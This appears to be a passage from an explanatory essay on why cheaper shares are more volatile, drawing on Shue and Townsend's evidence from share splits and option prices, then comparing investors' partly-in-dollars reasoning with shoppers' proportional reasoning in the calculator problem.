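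Shue and Townsend report that volatility falls by 20% to 30% when the price doubles. The lower end of that range fits their slope of −0.31 better, because 2^(−0.31) is 0.81, a fall of 19%. The 2019 version gives 34% for one comparison, which seems to come from reading a slope of −0.34 as the percentage change for a doubling. That linear approximation is accurate only for small price changes, and for a doubling, a slope of −0.34 implies a fall of 21%.

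The relationship between share price and volatility was equally strong after controlling for company size, which matters because small companies tend to have cheap, volatile shares. The relationship held even among the largest companies. Controlling for price, however, shrank the relationship between size and volatility by more than 80%.

### Evidence from share splits

Share splits provide a better test, because they change the price without changing the company. In a 2-for-1 split, each share becomes two shares at half the price. Companies usually announce splits about a month ahead, so the day of the split brings little news. Yet volatility rose by about 30% immediately afterwards and was still higher six months later. It rose less after 3-for-2 splits, which lower the price by only a third. It fell by more than 20% after reverse splits, which combine several shares into one and raise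 the price.

The proportion of shares held by institutions dropped only from 47.3% to 46.3% after a 2-for-1 split, which suggests that the cheaper shares attracted few additional amateur investors who trade on impulse. For comparison, a French reform that halved amateur trading reduced volatility by just 8.3%. The proportion of shares that changed hands fell after the split, although impulsive trading should increase it.

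Lower-priced shares also react more strongly to individual pieces of news. Among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, a doubling of the share price went with a reaction 20% to 30% smaller. At earnings announcements, lower-priced shares moved more in response to the same surprise, measured against analysts' forecasts.

Professional traders did not fully correct for the effect. Shue and Townsend compared actual volatility with the volatility implied by option prices for 921 splits of shares with traded options. Traders expected volatility to rise after a split, but by less than it did, and their expectations took about 100 trading days to catch up. Buying options that pay off when prices move a lot in either direction earned an average of 15% over the 40 trading days after a split.

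### Between ratios and differences

Shue and Townsend suggest that people think partly in percentages and partly in dollars, and so make mistakes whenever a task calls for only one of the two. This would explain why investors can misjudge share prices, where only percentages matter, and why shoppers answer the two versions of the calculator problem differently even though the dollar saving is the same.

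To compare the estimates on a common scale, suppose that when a price is k times as high, the dollar change that people treat as equivalent is k^s times as large. Then s is 0 for someone who considers only differences and 1 for someone who considers only ratios. For investors, s is 1 − θ.

| Evidence | s |
|---|---|
| Purchases in Somerville's experiment | 0.34 |
| Reactions to news about shares | about 0.7 |
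| Spread of shop prices in Pratt, Wise and Zeckhauser's data | 0.90 |

Under Somerville's estimate, a shopper who would only just make the trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator would need to save about $10 on a $125 one, far less than the $42 that a pure ratio rule requires. By this measure, investors who mistakenly think in dollars still come closer to a ratio rule than shoppers who mistakenly think in proportions. The comparison is rough because the tasks are so different and Somerville measured the effect of price ranges rather than prices.

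In principle, noisy logarithmic coding could produce the investors' mistake. In that theory, people pull their estimate of an amount towards the usual amount, so that a price of P seems proportional to P^β. An investor who correctly thinks that news is worth 5%, but takes 5% of the perceived price, would move the price by an amount proportional to P^β, which makes s equal to β. But if the logarithms of share prices have a standard deviation of 1, an s of 0.7 would require a great deal of noise, with ν equal to 0.65. The value of 0.07 that fitted Mosteller and Nogee's participant would give an s of 0.995, so investors would hardly make the mistake.

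Investors may simply react to the figures they see. For decades, newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal* printed only the dollar changes in share prices, and the iPhone's stock-tracking app has shown dollar changes by default. A survey in *Do Markets Think about Stocks Proportionally?* (Cohen, 2026) also suggests that investors deciding whether to sell in a falling market respond to nominal rather than proportional price changes. But price tags are also in dollars, and the calculator problem gives both prices in dollars without mentioning a percentage, so the students who would drive for one discount and not the other must have compared each discount with the price themselves.
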